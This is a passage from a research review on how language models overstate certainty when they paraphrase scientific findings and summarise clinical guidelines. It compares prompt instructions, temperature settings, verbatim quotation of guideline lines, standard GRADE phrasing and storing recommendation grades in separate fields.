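Pressure to shorten is a better-supported explanation. Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain than their source. But writing for a newspaper still made models more likely to overstate certainty after the researchers accounted for length and similarity in meaning. Even among rewrites within one word of the original length, several models overstated the certainty of roughly half of their news sentences. A tight word limit seems to make the problem worse, but removing the limit would not solve it.

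Models do not seem to strengthen the claims they agree with or weaken those they doubt. Belem and colleagues asked models whether they supported or opposed each scientific claim, and how confidently, then compared the answers with the changes in the rewrites. They found no meaningful correlation (about −0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1).

Familiarity with a claim could affect how firmly a model states it, even if belief in the claim does not. Belem and colleagues suggest that training data contain many general scientific claims and that models may repeat their usual phrasing, whereas a finding about one patient's X-ray has no usual phrasing. Popular guidelines would resemble the scientific claims, because websites and leaflets repeat their advice in many forms, some firmer than the panel's. Nobody has tested this idea on recommendations.

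### Instructions that name what to keep

Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one after another, to their prompts for scientific findings: "Preserve semantics of the original text", "Do not hallucinate" and "Preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, the five models' average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

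Most of this improvement came before the prompt mentioned certainty. The more general instructions had already reduced the rates to 42.8% and 47.3%, but inflation remained more common than deflation. The instruction on certainty brought the two roughly into balance. Over the whole experiment, inflation fell from 26.7% to 19.4% of paraphrases, and deflation fell from 23.9% to 20.7%. About four in ten paraphrases were still judged inflated or deflated at the end, although the model that judged them will have made some errors.

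Du and colleagues added a longer set of instructions to their prompts for hospital documents. Most relevantly, they instructed the model not to "convert uncertain or hedged statements into definite statements". They also instructed it to use only information from the source and to stay close to the original level of detail. The table shows the percentage of conditions that each model still mentioned.

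| Model and task | Same level as the source: before | Same level: after | Stated as definite: before | Stated as definite: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, handover summary | 43.3 | 62.5 | 41.9 | 24.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, handover summary | 45.6 | 62.5 | 38.1 | 23.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, handover summary | 44.4 | 56.2 | 37.9 | 29.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, patient version | 33.6 | 43.4 | 45.0 | 40.1 |
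| Gemini 2.5 Flash, patient version | 39.0 | 46.1 | 42.7 | 37.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, patient version | 37.8 | 47.7 | 42.8 | 34.4 |

The gains ranged from 7 to 19 percentage points. The instructions did not make the models over-hedge, since no more than 2% of conditions became more tentative than in the source. The models also left out fewer conditions. Patient versions improved less than handover summaries, perhaps because the prompt still asked for "plain, direct" language, which makes it harder to keep every qualification. Du and colleagues introduced all the instructions at once, so their results cannot show how much the instruction about hedges contributed.

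Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely overall in the study by Peters and Chin-Yee. When the prompt included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies", the odds of such a conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with a simple request for a summary (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Out of 100 summaries of medical abstracts, the number with a generalised conclusion rose from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek and from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A prompt telling the models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall.

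Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, but the results from hospital documents count against this explanation, because Du and colleagues also phrased their instruction as a prohibition and it worked. The two instructions may have had different effects because they named different errors. A model can turn "the drug reduced pain" into "the drug reduces pain" without stating anything obviously inaccurate, so a ban on inaccuracies doesn't clearly rule out the change. "Do not convert hedged statements into definite ones" describes the exact error to avoid.

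That cannot be the full answer, since "Preserve semantics" is just as general and still reduced distortion. But Belem and colleagues had models rewrite single sentences and measured certainty, while Peters and Chin-Yee had older models summarise whole abstracts and measured how broad the conclusions were. The same instruction could improve how well a model preserves certainty or breadth and still worsen the other.

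The instruction most relevant to recommendations is to consider strength and quality of evidence. In *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, GPT-5.2 worded most weak recommendations suitably after receiving this instruction. The improvement was much larger than any in the studies of certainty, though it came from a small sample. Grades may be easier to preserve than hedges because a guideline has only a few grades and defines each one, while hedges express many degrees of doubt.

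### Why the least random setting is not a safe default

A model chooses each word from a list of candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely candidate, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of zero for high-stakes summaries, because the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7. For example, if half the summaries at 0.7 had such a conclusion, about a fifth would at zero.

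When Belem and colleagues lowered the temperature from 1 to 0, distortion of scientific findings rose by 9% to 20%, depending on the model, and most of the additional distortions inflated certainty. Du and colleagues ran all their models at temperature 0, and hedges often disappeared.

The two findings are compatible if a low temperature exaggerates a model's existing preferences. Suppose a model gives "is" a 60% chance and "may be" a 40% chance where the source has a hedge. At a temperature of 1, it keeps the hedge 40% of the time, but at zero it never does. If the probabilities were reversed, the model would always keep the hedge at zero. A low temperature could therefore help with the past tense but harm hedges, or help one model and harm another. The studies also differed in their models, tasks and starting temperatures, so this is only a possible explanation.

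Changing the temperature setting is therefore a poor remedy for a hospital to adopt without testing. Most people who use a chatbot through its website or app cannot change it anyway.

### Quoting the panel word for word

A model cannot alter a guideline's wording if it only selects lines and does not write the answer. Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *SafeLLM* by numbering every line of a guideline and asking a model which lines answered a clinician's question. Ordinary software then assembled the answer from those lines, which guaranteed the original wording. Asking a model to copy the relevant text gives no such guarantee, because the model still generates each word.

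Three clinicians reviewed the answers that gpt-oss-120b selected for 96 questions about acute care at a London hospital. They judged 62.5% of the answers "just right" and found minor omissions in 8.3% but no major ones. The main fault was unnecessary material, which appeared in nearly 30% of the answers, partly because of the prompt's instruction to include a line when in doubt. Requesting the smallest safe set of sentences instead produced shorter answers, but 16.7% of them left out something major.

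The method worked less well on long documents. On NICE guidelines, three other models selected answers that averaged between 223 and 441 words, while the reference answers averaged 28. A two-step method gave shorter answers and usually better coverage. One model call drafted an answer from memory, and another copied sentences from the guideline that supported or corrected the draft.

Ive and colleagues measured relevance and coverage, but not whether obligation words were preserved. They also did not compare quotation with a model's free rewriting of the guideline, so the study cannot show how many errors quotation prevents. Quotation preserves the wording of each selected line by design, but it can still mislead if the model leaves out a neighboring line that says "conditional recommendation", or the panel's opposite advice for people with different priorities. Selecting whole recommendations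 instead of lines would reduce this risk.

Quotation also passes on whatever readers already find confusing, such as NICE's "consider".

### Fixed phrases

Guideline bodies could make their wording harder for both people and models to misread. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2019) gives standard statements for the results of systematic reviews. A review should say that a treatment "results in" a large reduction in an outcome when certainty is high, "likely results in" one when certainty is moderate and "may result in" one when certainty is low. When certainty is very low, the review should call the evidence very uncertain. The researchers refined the phrases in workshops and a survey of 110 people, most of whom worked on review or guideline methods.

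These phrases express certainty of evidence, not strength of recommendation. One of them, "suggests", remains an option for low-certainty evidence, although 57% of respondents found it unacceptable for that purpose. If the same guideline also uses "we suggest" for conditional recommendations, a model could easily mistake one of those recommendations for a statement about weak evidence.

Some panels use a program called BRIDGE-Wiz during their meetings. According to *Reviewing clinical guideline development tools*, it has authors state the strength of each recommendation, the level of obligation, and the balance of benefits and harms. In the protocol *Evidence-based guidelines for physiotherapy management of patients with multiple myeloma*, one group planned to use it to write recommendations that specify who must, should or may do what, to whom and under which conditions.

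That group's rules for choosing the word would still leave some grades unclear. "Should" covers both strong and moderate recommendations, so even if a model preserved the word, a reader could not tell which one the panel meant. The rules also reserve "may" and "could" for weak evidence, so they do not allow the "should" that a GRADE panel would need to strongly recommend an emergency treatment on low-certainty evidence.

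None of these papers tests either set of phrases with language models. The models that Park and colleagues studied treated "recommend" as much less binding than "must", so a test should check whether defining "we recommend" for the model corrects this.

### A separate field for the grade

A publisher could store the grade separately from the sentence, as a labelled entry such as "Strength: conditional", instead of relying on the verb to convey it. Software would print this entry beside the model's answer, so the model could not rephrase it. *Development of computable guidelines*, a checklist for guidelines that computers can process, already recommends consistent templates from which software can extract individual recommendations. It also recommends that panels state all the care options explicitly, which would help preserve the alternative in a conditional recommendation.

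The checklist is advice to guideline developers and does not test whether models relay such entries correctly. The closest evidence comes from Tan and colleagues, whose model extracted the strength of existing recommendations with few errors. Models could therefore help build these records for older guidelines, though a person would need to check the entries.

The entry should come from the guideline, not the model's judgement. In Wang and Chen's study, GPT-4o-mini's errors clustered in Class 2b and in recommendations based on limited data or expert opinion, for which a reader most needs the correct grade. Tayebi Arasteh likewise recommends an external check of the strength of evidence that a model states, instead of accepting it.

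A separate field also makes checking easier. Belem and colleagues suggest that a second model could compare each rewrite with its source and reject any that change its certainty. But when they swapped the order of the two texts in each pair, their own judge gave conflicting verdicts 7% to 18% of the time. A simple program can check whether the word "conditional" is still in the field, and it gives the same answer every time.

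### Whether clinicians put the hedges back

Hospitals often rely on clinicians to correct what a model writes. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied how clinicians at University of California clinics edited notes that AI systems had drafted from recordings of appointments. They compared 62,811 sections of these drafts with the final versions.

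Clinicians removed 6,990 hedging terms from the passages they rewrote and added 10,381. They added hedges to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all hedges from 3,135. Their most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly". Zhou and colleagues conclude that clinicians tend to make the drafts more tentative, which fits earlier interviews in which clinicians said they "tend to hedge more in medicine".

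However, the rewritten passages contained 49% more hedging terms but were also 43% longer, so the rate rose only from about 2.9 to 3.0 terms per 100 words. Most of the extra hedges may therefore have come with the extra text. The list of terms also included "or" and "if", which often don't express doubt. The word swaps are better evidence, but "likely" became "possibly" only 71 times.

The researchers did not compare the drafts with the original conversations, so a hedge that a clinician added could restore one that the AI had dropped, or it could express a doubt that the clinician never said aloud. Some clinicians in the earlier interviews described hedging as legal protection, which is a reason to add it whatever the draft contains.

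Clinicians are also better placed to correct a note about their own patient than a summary of a guideline, because they know how sure they were of the diagnosis. Few will remember whether a panel's recommendation was strong or conditional, and a confident "should" in the summary gives them no reason to look it up. Anyone editing the summary therefore needs to see the recommendation's grade beside the text.

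### The milk allergy recommendation with its grade attached

The most promising remedy combines a separate grade with the panel's own sentence, because neither depends on how well a model follows instructions. For oral immunotherapy in milk allergy, the stored record would look like this:

| Field | If having some milk matters more | If avoiding reactions matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's advice | Suggests oral immunotherapy | Suggests not having oral immunotherapy |
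| Strength | Conditional | Conditional |
| What "conditional" means | Most informed people with this priority would have the treatment, but many would not | Most informed people with this priority would decline the treatment, but many would not |
| Certainty of evidence | Moderate | Moderate |

When a patient asked about the treatment, software would print both columns and the panel's exact wording. The model would write only the explanation around them, for example: "You would swallow small doses of milk every day, and these can cause allergic reactions. Some people accept that risk so they can have a little milk. Others would rather keep avoiding milk. Which matters more to you?"

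Both columns have to stay together, because if the system retrieved only the first, a patient who dreaded reactions would get accurately quoted advice that was meant for someone else.

The model could still write "People with this allergy should have oral immunotherapy" in its part of the answer, but the sentence would appear next to a label that contradicts it. A program could also flag every "should" and "must" that accompanies a conditional recommendation. It would raise some false alarms, such as "you should talk to your doctor", so a person or a second model would have to review what it flags.

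Someone also has to enter the right grade. If a guideline contradicts itself, as this one does about the skin patch, whoever builds the record would need to ask the panel which grade it meant, because a wrong entry would reach every patient who asked.
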